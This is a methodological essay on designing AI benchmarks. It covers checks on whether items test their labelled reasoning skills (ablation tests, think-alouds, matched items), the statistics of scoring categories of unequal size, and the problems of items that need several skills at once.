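The result for weaker students is less damaging than it looks. Six of the 14 questions examined barely separated strong students from weak ones, so they were unlikely to show a difference. Students could apparently answer many of the questions from general knowledge without reading the passage, and such questions don't test any reading subskill. Nobody asked the teachers to explain their choices, so vague descriptions of the subskills may have caused some of the disagreement.

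Shin also describes two studies with the opposite result. In 1991, Brutten, Perkins and Upshur found that four raters agreed closely about the skills tested by questions from TOEFL, a widely used English exam. In Lumley's *Reading comprehension sub-skills* (1993), five readers were able to match skills to 22 questions after discussing the questions and clarifying the skill descriptions. Their joint judgement of each skill's difficulty correlated at 0.716 with the difficulty of the questions, as estimated from students' answers.

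The correlation is better evidence than the agreement because it involves what students did, and it accounts for about half of the variation in difficulty. However, experienced teachers can often tell that a question is hard, perhaps because the passage has rare words, and still be wrong about which skill it tests. Clear definitions and discussion evidently help judges agree, but none of the results Shin describes comes from observing how students reached their answers.

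Researchers also disagreed about whether reading has separate subskills. According to Shin, one researcher found four subskills in a set of test data in 1972, but another who reanalysed the data two years later could distinguish only word knowledge. Alderson concluded in 1990 that answering a test question probably involves several related skills. If that is right, judges who must name one skill will disagree even when they all understand the question.

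### Removing the information a skill would use

In an *ablation test*, the researcher removes the information that a skill would use and checks whether a solver still gets the answer. This doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what the question requires. For example, if deleting every "because" and "therefore" from a passage doesn't change the solver's answer, the solver didn't need those words.

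Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, designed one such test for each of 12 skills and applied them to ten question-answering datasets, including ARC. The solver was BERT-large, a language model from 2018, which they trained separately on each dataset. These are some of the results:

| Skill | What they changed | Average change in score |
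|---|---|---|
| Recognising vocabulary | Replaced words with codes for their part of speech | −52.6% |
| Following word order | Shuffled all the words in the passage | −38.4% |
| Understanding sentence structure | Shuffled the words within each sentence | −21.5% |
| Using function words | Deleted words such as "the" and "of" | −10.8% |
| Linking sentences | Shuffled the order of the sentences | −4.6% |
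| Arithmetic | Replaced numbers with random ones | −2.8% |
| Explicit logic | Deleted words such as "not", "every" and "if" | −1.3% |
| Explicit causality | Deleted words such as "because" | −0.4% |

When the words within each sentence were randomly shuffled, BERT-large could still answer most of the questions it had got right with the original text. Many questions in these datasets evidently didn't require the detailed understanding of sentences that reading tests are supposed to measure.

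The drop of 0.4% for causal words is much weaker evidence because it is an average over all the questions, including those unrelated to causes. To check a "causal" label, a designer should calculate the change only for items that carry it. Deleting "because" also may not remove the causal information. Most readers would still infer the connection from "The plant turned pale. It got no light." Sugawara and colleagues checked for this problem in 20 questions from each of two datasets. People could guess the missing function words in 55% of the questions from one dataset and 15% from the other, but they never needed those words to answer.

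The percentages in the table also understate the losses, because they are calculated from scores that include correct guesses. On ARC, shuffling the words within each sentence lowered BERT-large's accuracy from 52.7% to 46.4%, a loss of about 12% of the original score. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model lost 6.3 of the 27.7 points it had above chance, or 23%.

Guessing also makes it hard to tell which items a model can solve without the key information. Suppose a model gets 80 four-option items right, and 35 of them are still right after the designer removes that information. Guessing alone would get about 20 right. If s is the share of items the model can solve without the information, then s + (1 − s) ÷ 4 = 35 ÷ 80, so s is 25%, or 20 items. The designer has to repeat the test to find out which 20, for example with the options in a different order.

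A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The questions may need the missing information, or this solver may only have failed to find another way to answer them. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in BERT-large's training data. When Sugawara and colleagues trained the model on text with the words of each sentence shuffled, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 21.5% to 8.2%, so unfamiliarity probably caused much of the original drop.

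Comparing a model with human solvers can show whether it is answering questions without the skill they are meant to test. In one sample of 20 questions, the model got 75% right when all the words in the passage were shuffled, while people could find a reasonable basis for an answer in only 30%. One passage was about a teacher who calls up each student for praise and a high-five. From the shuffled words, the model correctly chose "He praises his students one by one". It may have relied on clues in the options that people don't notice.

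If BERT-large reliably answered a question without some piece of information, the question doesn't require that information. This holds even though BERT-large is now outdated and its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Testing stronger models can only add to the list of such questions, because they may find ways to answer that BERT-large missed.

### Ablation tests on current models

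For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran tests of this kind on eight large language models in November 2026. They deleted all the nouns from natural language inference items. For example, "The committee approved the budget" and "The committee never approved the budget" would become "The approved the" and "The never approved the". A person can't tell what these sentences are about but could still guess from "never" that they contradict each other.

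On MNLI, a popular dataset from 2018, the seven models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of their above-chance performance. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same models kept 14% to 29%.

The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested them on items that none of them could have seen. Of these, 168 imitated the style of MNLI and 148 avoided its best-known clues. With nouns removed from the items, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, and words like "never" therefore gone, all seven models tested this way did better on the items that avoided the clues. Clues in the wording explain this pattern better than memorisation does.

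When they saw the full text, the same models correctly answered 93% to 98% of the items without clues. They can draw the inferences when they have to, but a correct answer to an MNLI-style item doesn't show whether they did. A designer could label that item "logical inference" and give a model credit for a skill it has but didn't use.

Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, and it kept similar shares on MNLI and ANLI (43% and 38%). Although it was tested on only 400 items from each task, this result leaves open whether the contrast between the datasets applies to other reasoning models. The new items also had limited checking, since a single volunteer judged most of them.

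Damaged text can make a model favour one answer. When the researchers removed the nouns from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but the figure rose to 49% when they corrected for this preference. A designer who looked only at raw accuracy would overestimate how much the items depend on their nouns.

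Models can also answer from background knowledge instead of the text. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without evidence passages. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no useful clues in the wording of the questions and think the models most likely knew the answers. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, withholding the document had a much larger effect, lowering average accuracy over 12 models from 0.73 to 0.31. The models could still answer a fair number of questions about common sense or general policy, but did far worse on details specific to the document.

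Even when a question provably requires some piece of information, a model may answer correctly without it. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) uses language puzzles in which the examples contain everything a solver needs. The researchers removed one example at a time and counted how many questions became unanswerable from the remaining examples. Models often answered those questions correctly and rarely declined to answer. They may have guessed or already known something about the language.

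*Benchmark Profiling* (2025) disables parts of a Llama model instead of removing parts of the text, and compares the answers that the intact and altered versions give to the same question. This can show what one model uses to answer a question, but another model may not need the same thing.

### Checks a designer can run

In a *think-aloud*, the designer asks people from the intended group to say what they are thinking as they work on an item, which shows how they solve it. Weir, Yang and Jin, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Componentiality of L2 Reading*, recommend combining expert judgement of each question with test-takers' own accounts of how they answered it. A few solvers per item are often enough to reveal a different route. If 30% of people would take that route, at least one of five solvers will take it 83% of the time, and at least one of ten will take it 97% of the time.

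Talking through a problem can change how people solve it, and a model's written reasoning may not match how it got the answer. In their paper on the psychology of reading, Sugawara and colleagues also suggest asking about the intermediate steps. In the story about the princess, a reader who can say where she wandered after escaping should also be able to say who escaped and from where. A model that gets the final question right but the intermediate ones wrong probably took a shortcut.

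In an ablation, the designer removes the information that the labelled skill would use. In item 2 of the ten-item benchmark, the dry parked cars are the clue that a street-cleaning truck wet the road. Without the dry cars, rain is at least as plausible. A model that still reliably chooses the truck isn't reasoning from the cars, and may have learned that puzzles like this tend to have the less obvious answer. The designer should test several strong models, since the label is in doubt if even one still reliably gives the original answer.

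*Matched items* differ only in the skill being tested. The leaking tank question in item 4 asks how much the tank would have held at 3 p.m. if nobody had sealed the leak. In a matched version nobody seals it, and the question is simply how much the tank holds at 3 p.m. The subtraction is the same, but there is nothing to imagine. Suppose a model answers 40 such pairs:

| | Plain version right | Plain version wrong |
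|---|---|---|
| "What if" version right | 22 | 2 |
| "What if" version wrong | 12 | 4 |

The model gets 85% of the plain versions right and 60% of the "what if" versions. In 14 pairs, the model answered only one version correctly, and in 12 of those that was the plain version. If the two versions were equally hard, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, so imagining the alternative seems to cause difficulty. But in four of the 16 pairs where the model failed the "what if" version, it also failed the plain one, so arithmetic may explain some of the failures.

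A matched version can also change the correct answer. If the parked cars are wet too, rain becomes the more likely cause, and a model that always picks the truck will be wrong. Sugawara and colleagues similarly propose asking the same question about slightly different versions of a passage. The designer has to keep the versions as similar as possible in wording and length, or the model may be reacting to those instead.

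The labels should also help predict results on new items. To test this, the designer writes new causal items from the definition and records a prediction for each model before testing it. If causal scores on the old items predict the new results no better than total scores do, the label adds little information about the models. Better predictions only partly confirm the label, because the old and new items might share some other feature, such as long questions. The new items should therefore differ from the old ones as much as the definition allows, preferably in subject and format too.

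These checks take time, so a designer with thousands of items might run them on a random sample from each category and estimate the share of wrong labels. The designer can then use the formula for shrinking gaps to work out how much those errors could affect the category scores. An item that does not need its labelled skill can still count towards the total score, but it should move to another category or have none.

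## Scoring categories of unequal size

Calculating a category score takes one division once every item has a label, but interpreting the score is harder because the categories in a benchmark often differ greatly in size and difficulty.

### Scores from a handful of questions

In an early example, the 2018 ARC study, Boratko and colleagues ran six question-answering programs on their labelled sample and reported accuracy by reasoning type. Text Search picks the option that a search engine scores highest, word2vec compares the meanings of words, SemanticILP searches graphs built from the text, and the other three are small neural networks. All six are far weaker than current models. Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy.

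| Top reasoning label | Questions | BiDAF | DGEM | DecompAttn | word2vec | SemanticILP | Text Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question logic | 63 | 23.4% | 19.8% | 16.3% | 25.4% | 22.2% | 14.3% |
| Linguistic matching | 38 | 34.9% | 29.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Hypothetical | 27 | 22.0% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 29.6% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Causal / explanation | 25 | 26.3% | 29.3% | 25.0% | 28.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
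| Multihop | 19 | 25.9% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 11 | 47.0% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Algebraic | 8 | 15.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Physical model | 7 | 17.9% | 35.7% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Analogy | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| All questions | | 26.5% | 24.9% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 20.7% | 18.2% |

SemanticILP scored 100% on analogy and the other five programs scored 0%, but the category has only one question. The four smallest categories hold 27 questions, about 14% of the total, yet five of the six programs have their best score in one of them, and five have their worst score in one of them. Small categories tend to produce the highest and lowest scores because a few lucky or unlucky answers change their scores so much. Boratko and colleagues reasonably concluded that no program did significantly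 better on any type of question.

The question counts in the table add up to 199, but the paper describes 192 labelled questions. The counts for knowledge types in the same table also add up to 199, so the programs probably answered a few more questions than the paper describes. Another possible explanation is that tied labels put some questions in two categories, but ties would have had to add exactly seven to both totals.

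### How precise a category score is

A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved a score. The Wilson interval suits small categories, and *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles with adjustable difficulty, uses it for model accuracy. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the interval runs between these two values:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √((p(1 − p) + z²/4n) ÷ n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

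For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), gives an interval of zero width when a model gets every question wrong, even though eight wrong answers can't prove that it would never get one right. With the Wilson formula, the interval for 0 right out of 8 extends up to z² ÷ (n + z²) = 3.84 ÷ 11.84, or 32%.

word2vec's 0% on the eight algebraic questions is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 32%, well above its overall score. Text Search got three of the eight right, and its interval runs from 14% to 69%. The interval for SemanticILP's score on the single analogy question is 21% to 100%. In the largest category, question logic, word2vec got 16 of 63 questions right, and its interval of 16% to 37% is still too wide to tell whether it did better than guessing.

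The intervals narrow slowly as a category grows. For a model that scores 70%, they are:

| Items in the category | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 300 | 65% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

These intervals only account for luck in which items are in the category and how the model answered them. They don't cover mislabelled items.

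Suppose a designer wants to know whether a model that is right 70% of the time on causal items and 80% of the time on spatial ones would show that difference on a test. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of items needed in each category is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² = 290

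With 100 items in each category, the test would detect the difference less than 40% of the time. Detecting a gap between 70% and 75% takes about 1,250 items per category, and few benchmarks have that many for each kind of reasoning.

Comparing two models on the same category can take fewer items, because both answer the same questions. Suppose the better model is right and the other wrong on 12% of the items, and the reverse is true on 2%. The gap is again 10 points, but about 110 items are enough to detect it, since the items on which the models agree add no noise to the comparison. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the designer again needs nearly 300 items.

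Even on a whole benchmark of a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores.

### False weaknesses

The more categories a benchmark has, the more likely it is that one of them will look weak by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 20 categories, with 25 items per category. Each category has a 4.7% chance of scoring 64% or lower, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or 62%. The chance that at least one scores 96% or higher is 43%. A reader could easily mistake such scores for a real weakness and a real strength.

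Running a separate statistical test on every category doesn't solve the problem. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of a leaderboard based on users' preferences between models' answers, compares each model's win rate in a category with its win rate in all the others. This is sensible because it avoids comparing the category partly with itself. But testing 50 models in 20 categories would require 1,000 comparisons, and about 50 would pass a 5% test by luck alone.

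The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a result counts as a weakness only if its probability under chance alone is below 0.25%. A model with 80% overall would have to score 52% or lower on a category of 25 items. This prevents most false alarms, but it would also miss a category with a true accuracy of 64% most of the time. A better approach is to treat the lowest score as a lead and test the model on new items from that category alone. The new test needs no correction, because the designer chose the category before seeing the new results.

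### Two ways to average

Designers often combine category scores into one total, and the result can depend on how they do it. As *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) explains, a *micro-average* gives every document equal weight, while a *macro-average* gives every category equal weight. In a benchmark, the documents are items. The two averages can rank models in opposite orders:

| | Items | Model X | Model Y |
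|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 400 | 90% | 80% |
| Spatial | 80 | 50% | 70% |
| Numerical | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Micro-average | | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| Macro-average | | 63.3% | 76.7% |

Model X gets 360 + 40 + 10 = 410 of the 500 items right, and Model Y gets 320 + 56 + 16 = 392, so X leads on the micro-average. The macro-average is the mean of the three category scores, so Y's leads on spatial and numerical items outweigh X's lead on causal ones.

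Using the micro-average assumes that the benchmark has the mix of items the reader cares about. In this benchmark, 80% of the items are causal. If causal items made up less than about 69%, and the other two categories kept their 4-to-1 ratio, Y would have the higher micro-average.

That assumption often fails. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to occupations in the United States. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Only 1.4% of the matched tasks were in management, although 88% of management work is digital. An average over the tasks would mostly measure how well agents write software.

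The macro-average treats all categories as equally important, so it depends on how the designer drew them. If the designer split the causal category into six categories of equal size, and each model scored the same on all six, X would lead on the macro-average too, by 80.0% to 78.8%, although no answer had changed.

A macro-average is also less precise than a micro-average. Each numerical item counts 20 times as much as a causal item, so three quarters of the sampling variance in the macro-average gap comes from the 20 numerical items. If the models' errors are unrelated, the 95% interval for Y's lead of 13.3 points is about 3 to 24 points. X's micro-average lead of 3.6 points has an interval of about −1 to 8, so that lead could be due to chance.

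The choice often matters less than in this example. *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and the two averages gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 means identical). *TasteBench* (2026) tested twelve models on taste prediction, with 5 to 18 products in each of 24 categories. The correlation was lower, at 0.881, but the same model came first either way. Reporting both averages takes little extra work and shows readers whether the choice matters.

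### The mix in Humanity's Last Exam

One widely used benchmark with very unequal categories is the set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), gives these shares:

| Category | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
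| Biology and medicine | 11% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Other | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |

These categories are subjects, not kinds of reasoning, but their sizes affect the overall score in the same way. A model that improves by 10 points in mathematics gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in engineering adds 0.4. The paper acknowledges that mathematics and science carry more weight, which the designers chose partly because they wanted hard mathematics problems that test deep reasoning.

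The early results show how much this weighting can matter. Phan and colleagues published several models' accuracy on the text-only questions, both overall and in each category. The right-hand column below is the plain average of the eight category scores. All four models are now outdated.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Average of eight categories |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
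| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 5.1% |

On the macro-average, o3-mini's lead over DeepSeek-R1 falls from 4.9 points to 1.5, because o3-mini's best subject was mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this means little because about four fifths of Claude's lead comes from four engineering questions. Claude scored 9.7% in engineering and Gemini 3.2%, and the published percentages fit a category of 62 questions, so Claude got six right and Gemini two. Phan and colleagues also warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

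### Families of similar questions

Counting prompts can overstate how much evidence a category contains. *Humanity's First Exam*, the benchmark whose categories grew out of widely shared model failures, has eight prompts in its causal category. They form two *families*, each with one original prompt and three variants that keep its logic but change details such as names or clause order. Each model answered every prompt six times, so its category score summarises 48 answers to versions of just two original prompts.

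Suppose a model gets all 48 right. If the answers were independent, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval would be 93%. If only the eight prompts were independent, it would be 68%. If each family counted as a single success, it would be 34%. The designer has to decide which number fits the claim.

The variants aren't exact duplicates. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted its failure on the others in the same family, with a correlation (r) between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models. By the formula for effective votes, 8 ÷ (1 + 3 × r), eight prompts are then equivalent to between 5.0 and 6.3 independent ones, which is a modest loss. However, these correlations describe the whole benchmark and may not hold for its two causal families. Those families also test only two underlying tasks, which cover very little of causal reasoning.

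A single variant can dominate a family's results. In one spatial family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three prompts combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that this variant was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the rest. Whatever made it difficult would strongly affect the score of a category with only two families.

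### A share of errors is not an error rate

Kelly and colleagues also report that visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. This percentage depends on how many of the prompts are visual, so it doesn't show how often models fail on them. If 95% of the prompts had images, 73% would be less than a proportional share of the errors.

The appropriate comparison for the 73% is the share of all prompts that include an image, which is 316 of 544, or 58%. The benchmark's Vision group, with 204 prompts (37.5%), is too narrow because the 73% counts errors by cause, and a model can also misread a picture in a prompt from another group, such as a spatial puzzle.

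The error rates can be estimated from the published totals. The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers, about 4,050 of them from visual perception. They answered image prompts 316 × 6 × 18 = 34,128 times, so about 12% of those answers were visual errors. If all the other 1,500 wrong answers had been on text-only prompts, the error rate on those prompts would have been 6%. The models therefore failed on image prompts at least about twice as often as on text-only prompts.

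A language model classified the causes. A second model agreed on 84% of cases and put the visual share at 72%, so the estimate is probably good enough for this purpose. The scores by input type also support it. The nine best models reliably solved 83% to 97% of text-only families, meaning they got every variant right on all four tries, but only 64% to 89% of families with images.

### Harder items or a weaker skill

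A low category score, like the trainee teacher's science score, can come from harder items instead of a weaker skill. Scores from other models and from people help to show which is the cause.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model Kelly and colleagues tested, is a good example. As above, the model scores below are shares of families solved reliably. The human scores are the accuracy of single answers to the 315 original prompts, before filtering.

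| Group | GPT-6.2 Astra | Best other model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 98.3% | 97.5% | 76% |
| Reasoning and language | 88.9% | 88.9% | 77% |
| Spatial and positional | 90.1% | 86.4% | between 77% and 84% |
| Vision | 90.2% | 81.7% | 84% |

In the first column, GPT-6.2 Astra's lowest score is in reasoning and language. No other model did better in that group, so its items may be harder for models in general. The low score may also be partly luck, because the group has only 18 families and the model's interval runs from 72% to 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's largest lead over the other models is in vision, at 8.5 points.

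Comparing models only with each other hides weaknesses they all share. If every model is bad at counting objects, none will stand out. Comparing them with people can reveal these shared weaknesses. People did best on the visual prompts and worst on the mathematical ones. On the original prompts that survived filtering, the models did the opposite, averaging 98% accuracy in mathematics and 83% in vision. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. The visual prompts are evidently not hard in general, and the models' low scores on them indicate a real difference from people.

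The people and the models answered partly different sets of prompts, so only the order of the categories can be compared. People also worked without a calculator or any other software. A reviewer attributed 244 of their 248 wrong answers to their own mistakes, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Human accuracy is a useful reference point, but it doesn't measure difficulty equally well for every kind of solver.

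How designers select items also affects difficulty. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries each. Suppose models fail half the time on 50% of the candidate prompts in a counting category and on 5% of those in an arithmetic category, and never fail the rest. They would score 75% on all the counting candidates and 97.5% on all the arithmetic ones. After the filter removes the prompts that no model failed, they would score 50% on both, and the scores would no longer show that the models are much better at arithmetic.

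The filter can also keep easy prompts. A prompt that models fail 1% of the time still has an 18% chance of at least one failure in 20 tries. A category full of such prompts would later produce very high scores, which may be one reason the mathematical group still averaged 98%. Most of the 18 models came out after the selection, so they could also have improved more in some categories than in others. In either case, the scores measure performance on prompts chosen to expose failures, as Kelly and colleagues note, not how often models fail on everyday questions of each type.

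Selection has also affected the other benchmarks in this section. *Humanity's Last Exam* accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model tested got it wrong. Text-only questions were tested on six models and questions with images on four, so the filter was slightly stricter for subjects that rarely use images. The ARC Challenge Set left out questions that a simple search program could answer, which probably explains why Text Search scored below chance on it.

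### Dealing with small categories

The most direct remedy is to publish separate scores only for categories that reach a minimum size. The right minimum depends on the size of the differences that matter to readers. For its experiments, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and skill, merged any narrow category with fewer than 80 examples into a miscellaneous group. A model that scores 70% on 80 items has a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 79%, so this minimum is enough to find large weaknesses but not to rank categories a few points apart. *HumanSightBench* sets no fixed minimum but draws conclusions only about categories with enough items.

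A category score can depend mostly on its largest subcategory. On *HumanSightBench*, Qwen-3.8-Max scored 70.1% on semantic recognition and GPT-6-Astra scored 66.7%. This category has five subcategories, and the published percentages fit 156 items on colour and between 10 and 15 in each of the others, so the category score mostly reflects performance on colour. Qwen leads by 90% to 60% on actions and interactions, a difference of only three items.

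Balanced sampling gives every category about the same number of items, so the micro-average and the macro-average are nearly equal. For a model that scores 70% in each category, splitting 500 items evenly among three categories gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. With the 400, 80 and 20 items from the example above, the standard errors are 2.3, 5.1 and 10.2 points.

It is best to plan for balance when writing the items, because balancing a finished benchmark means discarding items from the large categories. *HumanSightBench* deliberately avoids discarding items for balance, although two of its seven categories hold 70.9% of the items and the largest is 11 times the size of the smallest. This seems right, because a macro-average gives the categories equal weight without discarding anything. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* had far more questions than it needed, so it could cap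 each narrow category at 150 examples per question format and lose little.

For benchmarks with families, the interval should be calculated with the family as the unit. Kelly and colleagues use a *family-clustered bootstrap*. A program draws whole families at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has as many as the original set. It then recalculates the score, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. With only two families, there are three possible mixtures, and the interval has zero width if the model got everything right in both. A designer with only two families should report their results separately.

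Repeated answers to the same question also require an adjustment for correlation. If ten answers to each question have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for effective votes counts them as only about 1.1 independent answers. The standard error is then three times what it would be for independent answers. This correlation explains how, as *evalci* reports, a properly calculated standard error can be more than triple the one researchers usually publish.

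A designer can pool small categories that are too important to drop. One way is to report only the score for the broad group. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the two causal families are part of a group of 18. The pooled score is more stable, but it no longer measures causal reasoning specifically.

*Partial pooling* keeps the separate categories and moves each score towards the model's overall score, with the smallest categories moving furthest. The weight on a category's own score is:

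variance of true category scores ÷ (variance of true category scores + sampling variance)

Suppose a model scores 80% overall, and its true category scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 0.0025. The sampling variance for a category of eight items is about 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 8 = 0.02, so the category's own score gets a weight of 0.0025 ÷ 0.0225 = 11%. If the model got four of the eight right, the pooled estimate is 0.11 × 50% + 0.89 × 80%, or about 77%. With 400 items, the weight would be 86%, and a score of 50% would become 54%.

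In *TasteBench*, where no category has more than 18 products, this method moved the category scores about 91% of the way to the overall average. The data contained very little information about differences between the categories. *Who Defines "Best"?* uses a related method that in effect adds some imaginary wins and losses to each category before calculating a model's win rate.

Partial pooling assumes that the categories are broadly alike, so it can hide a severe weakness in a small one. If a model can answer only half of all causal items correctly, its pooled estimate after eight questions would still look nearly normal. The designer should report the raw score and the number of items next to the pooled estimate, and write more causal items if the causal score matters.

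Leaderboards can also avoid ranking models on differences that may be due to chance. Scale Labs, which hosts a leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, sets a model's rank by counting the models whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own and adding one, so several models can share a rank. This rule is stricter than testing the difference directly, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Applied to category scores, it would leave many models tied in the small categories, which would usually reflect the evidence accurately.

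## When one question needs several skills

Many benchmark questions need two or more skills, and giving each question a single label can produce a badly misleading profile of a model's abilities. Suppose 100 items each ask how many objects are in a picture, which requires both reading the picture and counting. One model reads the pictures correctly 60% of the time and counts correctly 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, it gets 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the items right. Even if they aren't independent, it must score between 55% and 60%, as long as it needs both skills and never guesses.

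Annotators who can choose only one label call 60 of the items "counting" and 40 "vision". The model gets about 34 of the counting items and 23 of the vision items right, so its profile shows about 57% for each skill. A reader would conclude that the model is equally weak at counting and vision, although it rarely miscounts.

### What a single label hides

Majority voting discards the category that comes second. If seven annotators split four to three on each of 100 items, and vision wins 40 items and comes second on the other 60, vision gets 340 of the 700 votes, but the published labels for those 60 items don't mention it. The disagreement also lowers kappa, even though no annotator has made a mistake.

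The label then puts the blame for failures on the wrong skill:

| What went wrong | All 100 items | The 60 "counting" items |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reading of the picture | 38 | 23 |
| Only the counting | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Total failures | 43 | 26 |

A developer who saw the low counting score might train the model until it never miscounted, which would raise that score from 57% to 60%. Teaching it to read the pictures perfectly would raise the same score to 95%.

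Category scores that depend on the same skills also rise and fall together, as three models with different abilities show:

| Model | Counts correctly | Reads pictures correctly | "Counting" score | "Vision" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 95% | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| S | 60% | 95% | 57% | 57% |
| T | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

R and S have identical score profiles even though their weaknesses are opposite. T counts no better than R, but its counting score is 28.5 points higher. Across any set of models, the two category scores would be almost perfectly correlated, even if the ability to count were unrelated to the ability to read pictures.

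Items that need only one skill help to separate the skills, which is why *Humanity's First Exam* includes single-skill prompts. If the designer adds 50 items about counting things in a text and 50 about recognising a single object, Model R scores 74% on all items labelled counting and 59% on all items labelled vision. The scores now correctly place its counting above its vision, but the gap is 16 points instead of the true 35 because the mixed items are still in both categories.

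### Counting an item under several labels

Giving each item every label that applies helps only if some items need one skill without the other. The original 100 items would all get both labels, so the model would still score 57% in each category. Using multiple labels also changes what the category scores mean.

In a smaller example, a model answers 40 items:

| Labels | Items | Right |
|---|---|---|
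| Counting only | 10 | 9 |
| Vision only | 10 | 6 |
| Counting and vision | 20 | 11 |

The counting score is 20 out of 30, or 67%, and the vision score is 17 out of 30, or 57%. The model got 26 of the 40 items right, or 65%, but the average of its two category scores is 62%. The 20 mixed items lower the average because each one counts in both categories. On a benchmark where hard items tend to have more labels, the average of the category scores will usually be lower than the overall accuracy.

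The two scores are also no longer independent. One more right answer on a mixed item raises both by 3.3 points, so two low scores may come from the same wrong answers.

The 10-point gap between the two category scores comes entirely from the 20 items with a single label. The model got 9 of one kind right and 6 of the other, a difference of three out of the 30 items in each category. The gap would be the same if the model got all the mixed items right, or none of them. When the categories differ in size, the mixed items don't cancel out exactly, because each one changes the smaller category's score more.

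A test of whether the gap is due to luck should therefore use the unshared items. The gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true gap could still be zero. The usual formula for two separate groups of 30 would give 12.5 points, because it counts the shared answers twice, as if they were independent.

Splitting each item's weight equally among its labels stops the double counting. Each mixed item then counts as half an item in each category, the scores become 72.5% and 57.5%, and their average is 65% again. But this method still divides each failure equally among the item's categories, whatever caused it.

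Reporting each combination separately is more informative. The model scored 90% on counting, 60% on vision and 55% on items that need both. Multiplying the first two gives 54%, so the mixed items are about as hard for it as expected. A score of 20% on them would have suggested a further problem, perhaps with combining the skills. But seven categories have 127 possible combinations, so even a benchmark of 800 questions would average only about six items per combination.

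### StrategyQA and GIM

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that don't spell out the steps to the answer. One is whether the 40th president of the United States forwarded lolcats to his friends. A solver has to know who the president was and when these captioned cat pictures appeared, then compare dates. Workers broke each question into steps, about three on average.

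To find out which skills the questions need, two of the researchers discussed 100 of them. They labelled each question with the general strategy for breaking it down, and then with the reasoning and knowledge that each step required. A question could have several strategy labels. The most common were physical (13%), biological (11%), historical (10%) and temporal (10%). The researchers use the lolcats question as an example of a temporal strategy, but it plainly needs some history too.

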